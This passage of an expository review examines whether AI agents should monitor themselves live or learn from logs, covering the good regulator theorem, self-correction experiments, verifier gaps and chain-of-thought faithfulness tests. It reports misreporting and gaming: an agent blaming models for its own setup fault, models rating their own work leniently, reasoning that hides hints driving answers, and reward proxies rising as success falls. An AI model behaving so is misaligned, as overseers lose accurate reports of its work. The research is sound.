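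The system kept traces of every process, including those that analysed other traces, so the analysis itself could be checked. Morgan demonstrated a further layer that controlled the reflective one and argued that processing time grows only in proportion to the number of layers, but the top layer still goes unchecked.

The thesis demonstrates learning from success and failure on an example problem. Its evaluation measures computing performance, including how long plans of different complexity take to interpret and how much faster the system runs on several processors. The results show that tracing at this level of detail is practical in a small world, but not whether the reflective layer solves more new problems than a simpler learner would.

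### Why these traces were informative

All of these programs had much better records than most present-day agents do. They made decisions by applying explicit rules and procedures, so a record of those was a record of the reasons. When HACKER tried to move A to the table, the stack showed which step had called for the move, and that step was the actual cause. The refund agent's log has only the model's stated reason.

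LEX and PRODIGY also searched through several options before settling on one. Their traces often showed the results of both good and bad choices, and if a branch was missing, the program could easily go back and explore it. The log for order 5127 contains only one path, so it can't show how the customer would have responded to a refusal.

The designers also listed what could go wrong. Sussman chose the types of bug, Minton the four kinds of event, and Cox and Ram the patterns of faulty reasoning. LEX needed no list of faults, but its designers still had to define a good step. They could do this work because the domains were small. A program can contain the physics of a few blocks, but a shop's policies have exceptions that nobody wrote down. Zito-Wolf considers a complete and correct theory unrealistic for many domains, and notes that researchers were already looking for ways to act on partial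 and inconsistent knowledge. Fault attribution in present-day agents has to be done without such a theory, and usually without a complete trace.

These programs relied on self-models as well as logs, so they don't show that a log can replace a self-model. PRODIGY could explain its traces because it had a theory of how it made decisions, as well as a theory of the blocks or the workshop. Meta-AQUA had a library of ways its own reasoning could fail. The designers had written these simple self-models in advance, and the programs didn't need to use them until there was a trace to explain.

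## The view that a system must monitor itself while it works

The main reason for thinking that systems need to monitor themselves while they work is that, outside the laboratory, they often can't undo a mistake. HACKER could return its blocks to the table after a failed plan, and LEX could go back to an earlier step of an integral. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) describe a satellite that mission control commanded to turn and observe a distant star. The turn pointed its communications dish away from Earth, and mission control had forgotten to include a command to turn back. The satellite could no longer receive instructions, and the controllers had to wait months for its orbit to bring it back into position. An onboard log would have helped only if the satellite had read it in time and compared the silence with some expectation of regular contact.

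Minsky (2005), in *Levels of Mental Activities*, points out that nobody could safely learn by trial and error that cars are dangerous. A person crossing a street instead predicts what each action would lead to and compares the predictions before moving. These predictions can draw on other people's experience. Similarly, a company that runs a thousand copies of an agent can use the log of one copy's disaster to protect the others, but the log comes too late to help the copy that produced it.

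Other faults leave no sign in the log. Anderson and colleagues describe a robot in a driving contest that ran into a fence its sensors couldn't detect. It kept trying to move forward until somebody shut it down to keep its motors from burning out. Since it had registered no obstacle, its log might have looked like a record of normal driving. A later reader could find the fault only by comparing the commands to move with the distance covered, which the log would have to include.

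The recorder's designer therefore has to know something about the system before it runs. In *Reflective Thinking*, Minsky asks a related question about people: how and when does the mind make the records it reflects on, and what processes organise them?

### The good regulator theorem

A well-known mathematical argument supports the idea that control requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator that responds to a changing system to keep the results steady. For example, the weather outside a building may be cold, mild or hot, and the regulator can heat the building, cool it or do nothing. The weather and the response together determine the indoor temperature.

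In their notation, S is the set of states of the system, R the set of responses and Z the set of outcomes. The probabilities of the states are fixed, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator is one that makes H(Z) as small as possible. The proof has four steps:

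1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes heats the building on cold days and sometimes does nothing, and that these responses produce different temperatures.
2. Using one response slightly more often, and the other slightly less, would make one temperature more common and the other rarer. It is always possible to choose the direction that makes their probabilities more unequal, which lowers the entropy.
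3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. In an optimal regulator, every response used in a given state must produce the same outcome.
4. One can then keep a single response for each state and drop the others without changing the results. What remains is a function h: S → R, which assigns one response to each state.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always has this form. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions correspond to the system's states. This is a weak sense of "model", since a three-row table is enough for the building. If one response gave the same result in all weather, the table could list that response three times and contain no information about the weather. The entropy measure also covers only how steady the result is, not how good it is, so a building that is always at 40 degrees would count as perfectly regulated.

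The proof is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. A regulator that chooses at random between two equally good heaters is as successful as one that always chooses the same heater, but its choice isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and call them unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different result that applies to every successful regulator. They show that an observer can always interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as the regulator receives new information. These beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer interprets the system. They are also about the environment even when the system is regulating itself, so the result doesn't show that a system needs a model of its own decision-making.

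Neither theorem settles whether a system must build its model while it works. The regulator must use the function h when it acts, but h could have come from anywhere. Conant and Ashby allow that a model may simply develop as somebody improves the regulator. A shop would meet their definition if it revised its agent's instructions every night until the agent gave the right response to every kind of request. They also allow the probabilities to change slowly, if the function changes with them. Nightly revisions could keep up with a gradual change in what customers ask for, but not with a sudden one.

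The paper contains a better argument for acting early that doesn't depend on the theorem. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from regulators that respond to the causes of errors. If a cow's blood becomes too cold, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but normally the skin detects cold air first and the cow warms up before its blood temperature falls. A regulator that waits for errors can never eliminate them. Offline analysis also has to wait for an error, but the correction it produces can act on the causes of later ones. If the shop's agent learns to count from the delivery date, it can prevent the next late refund instead of correcting it afterwards.

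### Noticing a problem during the task

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis proposed the *metacognitive loop*, in which a system notes that something is wrong, assesses the problem and guides a response into place. To do this, the system needs expectations about its own performance, such as how long a step should take.

Anderson and colleagues argue that self-monitoring is easier than monitoring the world, which is too large and changeable to model in full. The system is much smaller, and it can ignore changes in the world that don't affect its performance. It also doesn't need to identify a fault, because it can ask for help or stop in a safe state if it detects only that something is wrong.

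They tested the idea on a program that moves around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. The program uses *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of each action a in each square s. After every action it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new square, and b ranges over the actions available there. The learning rate α, set at 0.5, controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The program takes a random action 5% of the time.

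After 10,000 actions the researchers suddenly changed the rewards, for example by swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10. They tried 22 such changes, with 20 runs of each, and measured performance over the next 10,000 actions. A score of 1 would mean the greatest possible average reward.

| Response to the change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning, with no monitor | 0.530 |
| After three unexpected rewards in a row, discard everything learned and start again | 0.545 |
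| The same, but also react to long delays and falling average reward | 0.546 |
| Act mostly at random for 2,000 actions | 0.510 |
| The same, but reduce the randomness gradually | 0.526 |
| Judge how serious the change is, then either start again or explore more for a while | 0.567 |

The best monitor improved the average score by about 7%. The benefit was greatest after large changes. After small changes, the simplest monitor did worse than having no monitor because it discarded knowledge that was still useful. Exploration lowered scores at first but raised them later. Over the last 2,000 actions, the programs that had explored at a steady rate scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for standard Q-learning.

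Monitoring also rarely detected when a penalty became a reward, because the program had learned to avoid the corner where the penalty had been.

These monitors are very simple self-models that consist of a few stored averages. They compare those averages with a record of recent rewards, so even live monitoring involves reading a log, though a very recent one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on speed, because it didn't include a program that reviewed its log at longer intervals.

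A recent experiment with language models found a larger effect. In *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026) asked agents to design a battery pack with the highest possible capacity within limits on size, voltage and temperature. An agent could make up to 30 attempts, and a numerical simulator evaluated each one. The plain version received the simulator's feedback and its full design history. A second version also received a summary of its progress and had to state whether it was improving and what was holding it back. In a third version, a separate agent made this assessment and suggested what to try next, much like Minsky's B-brain.

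Over 30 runs of each version, the average capacity was 72 ampere-hours for the plain version, 106 for the self-assessing version and 141 for the version with a separate monitor. All three had access to the same history, so the extra capacity came from how they used it. But the self-assessing version had explicit instructions to try alternatives and aim for higher performance, which may explain part of its advantage over the plain one. Its comparison with the separately monitored version is more informative about the value of a separate monitor, although the researchers tested only one design problem.

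### A robot that worked out its own shape

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines*, built a four-legged robot that did not know how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and could measure the tilt of its body. It discovered its shape in a repeated cycle:

1. The robot makes a movement and records what its sensors detect.
2. It creates 15 candidate models of its body that could explain all the data recorded so far.
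3. It simulates possible movements on these models and chooses the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. It performs that movement, adds the result to the record and revises the models.

After 16 physical movements, the robot used its best model to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, it repeated the cycle, starting from its best earlier model. It inferred that the leg was shorter and found a different way to walk.

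This robot has an explicit self-model, but it builds that model from stored data, between movements. It needs few movements because it rehearses in simulation. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not safely perform hundreds of thousands of trials, since it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

Bongard and colleagues also tested a version that performed 16 random movements and then analysed the whole record, which is close to pure offline analysis. It found the correct body plan in 7 of 30 experiments, compared with 13 for the version that chose its own movements. A version that alternated random movements with modelling succeeded in only 8, so the advantage didn't come from analysing the data sooner. After the damage, the robot's estimate of the shortened leg's length was wrong by an average of 2.2 centimetres when it chose its movements, and by 5.6 when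 it analysed a finished record of random ones.

This is good evidence that a system can use a self-model to decide which data to collect. The model was wrong in more than half of the experiments before the damage, and the researchers used the most successful model for walking. They chose it by how closely the candidate models agreed, which the robot could have calculated without knowing its true shape.

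### Control over the learning process

A system might also monitor how it learns, as well as how it performs a task. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that present systems improve by following loops that people fixed in advance. They think lasting improvement requires the system to take over three functions: assessing its own abilities and the available ways of learning, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the learning worked so that it can change its plans. They call learning *intrinsic* if the agent makes these decisions and *extrinsic* if a fixed mechanism does.

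A fixed loop can fail because the tasks change. For example, training a model on its own correct solutions may work for mathematics but not for fine motor skills. A loop can also fail because the system changes. If an agent's ability to produce answers improves faster than its ability to check them, a loop that relies on the agent's checks will gradually stop helping.

Liu and van der Schaar support their argument with case studies. One is Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, tracks its skills and chooses what to learn next. It did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts, though its way of learning never changed. Liu and van der Schaar accept that this evidence is preliminary. They also warn that an agent in full control of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or develop values that conflict with people's, so they favour sharing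 control between people and agents.

This view is compatible with offline analysis, because evaluating a learning plan requires records of its effects over a long period. The disagreement is about whether people or the system should decide how to use those records. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) repeats the criticism of fixed loops and describes newer systems that revise even the tests they use to evaluate themselves.

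In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to let a program edit its own learning process. Their program has one part that performs a task and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself, after reading stored results from earlier versions. They compared it with a version whose rewriting part stayed the same. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the editable version reached a median accuracy of 71%, and the fixed version scored zero.

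The original program's zero exaggerates the difference, because the program didn't give its answers in the required format and part of the improvement came from learning to do so. Zhang and colleagues also adapted an earlier system's fixed loop to the task by hand, and its score of 59% was not significantly different from 71%. A later test gives Liu and van der Schaar's argument more support. Zhang's team moved the improved rewriting part to a new task, grading mathematics solutions, where it raised the score from zero to 62% in 50 rounds, while the original rewriting part typically made no progress. The improved part had added its own log of scores and a memory of what earlier changes had achieved, so better record-keeping was probably one reason for its success.

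A system given control over an improvement process will not necessarily use it well. In *FreeEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) let a language model decide how to improve another agent's harness, including which changes to test, how often to repeat a test and when to stop. With only general instructions, the model raised the agent's score on new tasks by an average of 0.6 percentage points across four benchmarks. The researchers then used the results and traces of complete improvement attempts to revise the instructions. The revised instructions added another 6.9 points, and did better on all four benchmarks than instructions that a model had rewritten without seeing any results.

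In a separate test on customer-service tasks, Kong and colleagues varied which model was in control. The stronger models produced improvements, but the weakest, Haiku 4.5, did not. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the researchers ran each search only once and the customer-service benchmark had only 29 new tasks. The results still suggest that a system can learn to manage its own improvement by studying past attempts.

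### What the two sides disagree about

An offline analyst also needs a model of the system, at least to know what the recorder captures and which parts could have caused a fault. The two sides differ on when to build the model, how detailed it should be and whether the system must be able to use it before acting. These choices are partly independent. For example, the shop could build a check from last month's logs and run it before every refund, which would be live monitoring with a model built offline.

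More detail makes a model slower to build and use. Minsky, who ruled out analysing everything from moment to moment, concludes in *Reflective Thinking* that a mind needs several incomplete models of itself. Bongard and colleagues' robot ran about 250,000 simulations in each experiment, which is practical while it is at rest but not while it is falling. Bongard and colleagues also note that animals' senses are often too slow to guide rapid movement, so they must predict the result of the movement. In such cases even a monitor that reads the latest record would be too late, so the system needs a model that is already running.

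According to Anderson and colleagues, a live check is worth having when D × V > F × I, where D is the number of real problems it detects, V the average value of responding to one, F the number of false alarms and I the average cost of each. Suppose the shop issues 10,000 refunds a month, each for 60 euros, and 100 of them are late. A check that catches 80 of these saves 4,800 euros. If it also delays 2% of the valid refunds, at a cost of 5 euros each, the false alarms cost 990 euros, so the check is worthwhile.

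Now suppose that log analysis reduces the number of late refunds to 10. The check catches 8 of them and saves 480 euros, but its false alarms cost about 1,000 euros. Successful offline analysis can therefore make live monitoring unnecessary for cheap, familiar mistakes, but not for a mistake that would be disastrous the first time it happened.

The case for live monitoring then depends on whether general expectations can catch unfamiliar faults. An expectation of regular contact could have alerted the satellite, but general expectations would probably have missed the refund on order 5127, as would a B-brain with no information about refunds. To stop it, the monitor would have had to compare the delivery date with the refund policy, and the shop might not have thought to add this check until it had read the log.

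## The view that a log cannot teach a system anything without outside feedback

The shop can learn from the log that it needs such a check only if whoever reads the log can tell that the refund was wrong. Sceptics doubt that a system can recognise its own mistakes in this way. An agent that made a mistake because it lacked some knowledge will still lack that knowledge when it reads the log, and will probably approve the mistake again. A theorem from information theory supports part of this argument.

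### The data-processing inequality

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero if Y has no bearing on X. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state the *data-processing inequality* in a form that fits log analysis:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

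Here M is an unknown fact about the world, D is the available data, B is the analyst's background knowledge, and Y is whatever the analyst produces, such as a diagnosis or a note. If D is the log, Y can't contain more information about M than the log and the background knowledge together, however long the analysis takes.

Suppose the analyst thinks the 14 days are equally likely to run from delivery or from the last update to the order record, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Without the complaint in its last line, the log for order 5127 would be the same under either rule, because the agent would have found the same dates and made the same payment. The log would therefore provide 0 bits about the rule, and rereading it wouldn't reduce the analyst's uncertainty.

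But if the accounts team always objects to late refunds and never to valid ones, its complaint provides the whole bit. If the team is right only nine times out of ten, whichever rule applies, its verdict provides about 0.53 bits on average. Hindsight therefore doesn't violate the inequality, because the later analyst has more data than the agent had.

But some errors are visible without the complaint:

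| Question | Log without the complaint | Log with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| How many days had passed since delivery? | The order lookup gives the answer, 20 | Same answer, and the analyst knows which session to check |
| Which date starts the 14 days? | No answer, unless the analyst already knows the policy | Probably the delivery date |
| Had somebody approved an exception? | No answer | No, according to the accounts team |

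An analyst who knows the policy can therefore find the error by subtracting one date from another. The sceptical argument holds when the system lacked the knowledge it needed, but it is too strong for slips, where the system had that knowledge and failed to apply it.

An agent's log also contains more than the agent's own output. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a system that has no outside input, a model that repeatedly generates its own training data. Let P<sub>t</sub> be the model's parameters in round t, Q<sub>t</sub> the data it generates from them, and X the ability it is trying to acquire. Then:

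I(X; P<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(X; P<sub>t</sub>, Q<sub>t</sub>) = I(X; P<sub>t</sub>)

The equality holds because Q<sub>t</sub> comes only from the model and random noise, so it adds no information about X. This assumption would not hold if the system used external data or checks against correct answers. It also does not hold for the refund agent's log, because the delivery date came from a database.

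### How computation can help without new information

The inequality limits how much information an analyst can obtain, but analysts rarely reach that limit. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list in which one of n positions is marked and a learner has inspected only the first b. For example, suppose that exactly one of 1,024 logged refunds was late. The analyst's average information about which one it was is:

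log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂ (n − b)

This amount rises from 0 bits at the start to 5.5 after 512 refunds and 10 at the end, although the log contained all 10 bits from the beginning. Every method of analysis obeys the inequality, so Zenil and colleagues argue that the inequality can't be used to determine which method will work best.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures information from the perspective of a particular learner. The inequality doesn't hold on that measure, because processing data can make it more useful to the learner. In an early example, PRODIGY became faster by using rules that its theory already implied.

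Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, apply this idea to language models, which are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Computing the answer to which a model gives the highest probability can be extremely hard, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A system can exploit this difference through *sharpening*, which shifts a model towards the answers that it rates most highly itself:

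π̂(x) ≈ argmax<sub>y</sub> r(y | x)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer, r the model's own rating and π̂ the sharpened model. In tests with seven models on six tasks, the researchers drew up to 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than the standard method of choosing the most probable next piece of text at every step. Training on the selected answers also improved the models.

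Sharpening works only if the model already gives good answers some probability and its ratings are related to quality. If the refund agent has learned to count from the last update, sharpening could make it do so more consistently.

An offline analyst can also compare many runs. If the agent counted from delivery in 190 similar cases and from the last update in 10, the analyst could pick out the 10 without outside feedback. But it could not be sure the majority was right.

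### Experiments on self-correction

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, criticise its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

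| Model and task | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The gains in the third column are partly artificial. If the process stops at the first correct answer, revision can never lower the score, and even random guesses would raise it on multiple-choice questions. The losses in the last column are more informative. Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute them to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning. In school mathematics, for example, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

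They also found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction depended on poor initial instructions. On one writing task, the request for feedback explained the requirements more fully than the original request. When they gave the full requirements at the start, the first answers scored 81.8 and the self-corrected answers scored 75.1.

Comparing several answers worked better than criticising them. A GPT-3.5 model solved 76.7% of the mathematics problems with a single answer and 88.2% by majority vote among nine. Three copies of the model that debated for two rounds also produced nine answers, but solved only 83.0%. This supports analysing many runs together, though a vote can't remove a mistake that most runs share.

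Newer experiments show that the result depends on the model and the task. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. Revision without feedback lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as:

Δ = (1 − a) r − a h

Revision raises accuracy when a, the accuracy of the first answers, is below r/(r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and h is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. For the model Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, r was 35.0% and h was 19.1%, which puts the break-even point at 65%. The model started at 17.4%, and revision raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. With the same r and h, a model that started at 95% would lose about 16 points.

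This is a serious problem for a system that already works well. Suppose the shop's agent makes the right decision on 99% of refund requests, and a review of the log catches 80% of the wrong ones. The review would still do more harm than good if it overturned more than about 0.8% of the correct decisions, assuming both kinds of error are equally harmful.

A system can reduce the harm by choosing which answers to revise. One model's accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier selected which answers to revise. Zhang describes the classifier results as exploratory. The classifier had learned from questions with known answers, so the system did use outside feedback, but at an earlier stage.

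Revision is more reliable when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would satisfy them. Such values can be hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed set by going through the formula once. The models revised their answers without tools or feedback, removing an average of 66% of their errors. Each model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the formulas, compared with up to 13% of questions on tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether several independent attempts would have helped as much as the revisions.

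Whether a model can correct an error without outside feedback also depends on the kind of error. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. A planted error is more like a slip than a gap in knowledge, since the model might not have made it on its own. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models do, because their errors are deeper.

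### The gap between producing and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain by checking its own answers. Let J(f) be the average score of answers from model f, and J(f<sub>g</sub>) the average score after model g has checked those answers and filtered out the ones it considers poor. In this simplified notation, the gap is:

gap(f, g) = J(f<sub>g</sub>) − J(f)

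In self-improvement, the same model produces the answers and chooses which to keep. Suppose it produces 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and keeps 50 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% among all the answers and 71% among those it kept, a gap of 11 percentage points. If it had kept correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would have been zero.

The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from models of various sizes. On factual questions the gap was below 1 point for every model, including one that answered 41% of them correctly. Recognising a correct fact apparently takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. This result is the clearest experimental support for the sceptical argument.

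The results for small sudoku puzzles were different. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points, but the smaller models gained almost nothing. An easy way to check answers therefore helps only if the model can do the check.

When the researchers repeatedly trained models on a selection of the models' own answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models couldn't recognise correct answers that they rarely produced. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training mathematically and uses early results to estimate where it will stop. It also finds that a limited amount of external data has a similar effect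 on final performance no matter when it is added.

Song and colleagues also tested pairs of models in which one checked the other's answers. The gap was larger when the checker was more capable and smaller when the model producing the answers was more capable. This supports Meituan's use of a stronger outside model as the analyst, but suggests that the analyst will find fewer faults as the agent improves.

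### Bias in judging one's own work

A model may have the knowledge to find its mistakes and still rate them too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports tests in which 10 frontier models rated code and the actions of agents. The models often rated the same action higher when the layout of the conversation implied that it was their own. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and was much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models.

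This is an argument for offline analysis. The shop can give the log to the model in a fresh session and present it as the record of an unnamed agent. This should remove much of the bias, but it would not give the model any knowledge it lacked.

Models can also score their own answers generously when they aren't comparing them with anyone else's. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. An agent that scores its own work this way could find a good human correction in its log and still keep its own version.

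A model can also misread the feedback it gets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a task from its own staff's work, running an experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, the amount of text they could generate, so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up, even though the evidence of the fault was in its results.

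Explicit standards probably help, as the step-by-step checks did in Mohammadi's simulated refund desk.

### What happens when the verifier is weak

A system that tests many revisions and keeps those with the best scores will select for errors in the verifier as well as real improvements. Suppose an agent proposes 100 revisions, of which 5 are useful, and the verifier accepts 90% of the useful ones and 10% of the rest. On average, it accepts 4.5 useful revisions and 9.5 others, so about two-thirds of the accepted revisions are not improvements. Proposing 1,000 revisions of the same quality would not change that proportion.

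Song and colleagues observed a related effect when models compared their own answers in pairs and the winners advanced to the next round. Later rounds generally improved accuracy less, because a growing share of the remaining wrong answers were ones the model couldn't recognise as wrong.

The master's thesis *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) includes a similar case from robotics, in which an agent revised the training of a simulated robot that had to insert a plug. Adding a phase in which the robot pushed the plug through raised its best success rate from 0.78% to 1.17%. A deeper push then earned a higher reward but lowered the success rate, so a system that looked only at the reward would have kept the change.

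The risk is greater if the same model proposes the changes and judges them. Zenil and colleagues warn that a rising score may show only that the system agrees with itself more. In the extreme case, a model trains on its own unfiltered output. At best, it reproduces itself exactly, so the training has no tendency to improve it. In their simplified model, training on a finite sample of N outputs also removes, on average, 1/N of the remaining variety each round. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this can develop into *model collapse*, in which models gradually lose information about the variety of the original data. For the shop, this could mean an agent that handles ordinary refunds well but loses the ability to handle unusual ones.

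Outside data can prevent this, and a system may need less of it over time. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that takes a share α<sub>t</sub> of each update from reliable outside data and the rest from itself. The fraction of the original error that remains after t rounds is:

β<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α<sub>0</sub>)(1 − α<sub>1</sub>) … (1 − α<sub>t−1</sub>)

The share of outside data can fall towards zero and the error will still shrink towards zero, provided the share falls slowly enough. If the shares in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds, and it keeps shrinking. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains.

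### Tasks that supply a sound verifier

Verifiers are most dependable in mathematics and logic, because a proof checker can test every step of a formal proof. LEX used a simpler verifier, which checked whether an integral sign remained. In engineering, a system can measure speed or energy use against limits it didn't set itself. In science, it can run an experiment, though the result still needs interpretation, as GPT-6 Astra's mistake shows. Software has test suites, but a program can pass every test and still have a fault nobody thought to test for.

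Only some parts of customer service can be checked automatically. A few lines of code can check whether a refund was within the refund window, and the payment system can confirm that the money arrived, but neither can determine whether a reply was considerate or an exception was fair.

Complaints can fill part of this gap, but they are a biased sample of the agent's mistakes. The accounts team objects to refunds that the shop should not have paid, while a customer whose valid request the agent refused may shop elsewhere without complaining. An agent that learns only from the accounts team's complaints could become too strict and still appear to improve. The shop would also need staff to review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody complained about.

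## Whether a log contains the real causes of a decision

A reviewer who finds a wrong refund still has to work out why the agent paid it. The log for order 5127 contains one explanation, the agent's statement at 14:00:09 that the order had arrived five days earlier. If that is why the agent paid, the shop should make the two dates harder to confuse. If the agent gave in to an annoyed customer and used the date as an excuse, that fix might not help.

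### Three kinds of record

A log can contain an agent's actions, their results, the reasons the agent wrote down, and its model's *activations*. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text.

| Record | Cost to store | What it shows about order 5127 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | A few kilobytes per session | The agent received both dates and then paid 60 euros | Which date it used, if either |
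| Written reasons | Usually a few more kilobytes | The agent gave a date calculation as its reason | Any influence the agent didn't mention |
| Internal states | Gigabytes per session | Every number that led to the payment | What the numbers mean |

Suppose the agent's model has 80 layers, and each layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token (a piece of text slightly shorter than a word). Storing these numbers at two bytes each takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 4 gigabytes for a session of 3,000 tokens. The text of the same session takes about 12 kilobytes.

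It is cheaper to recompute the internal states when they are needed than to store them. If the shop saves the exact text and a copy of the model, it can run the text through the model again and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. A shop that rents its model from a developer usually can't do this.

Models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, but a customer's log may contain only a summary of it. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers may be reluctant to share the original text because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

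### Testing stated reasons with hints

People can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

Researchers test language models in a similar way:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
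2. They ask the same question again in a new session, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. The hint may be that a Stanford professor favours that answer.
3. They select the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. They check whether the written reasoning in these cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The researchers changed only the hint, which is good evidence that it caused the switch, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

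Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one test, the prompt included example questions whose correct answer always came first. The models began to favour the first option but gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards that hints made easier to earn, the models relied on the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. So if a system learns from its own results, its log may not explain how it got them.

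Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

These percentages depend heavily on the grading method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared two ways of grading the same answers. One used a language model to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The other searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

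| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

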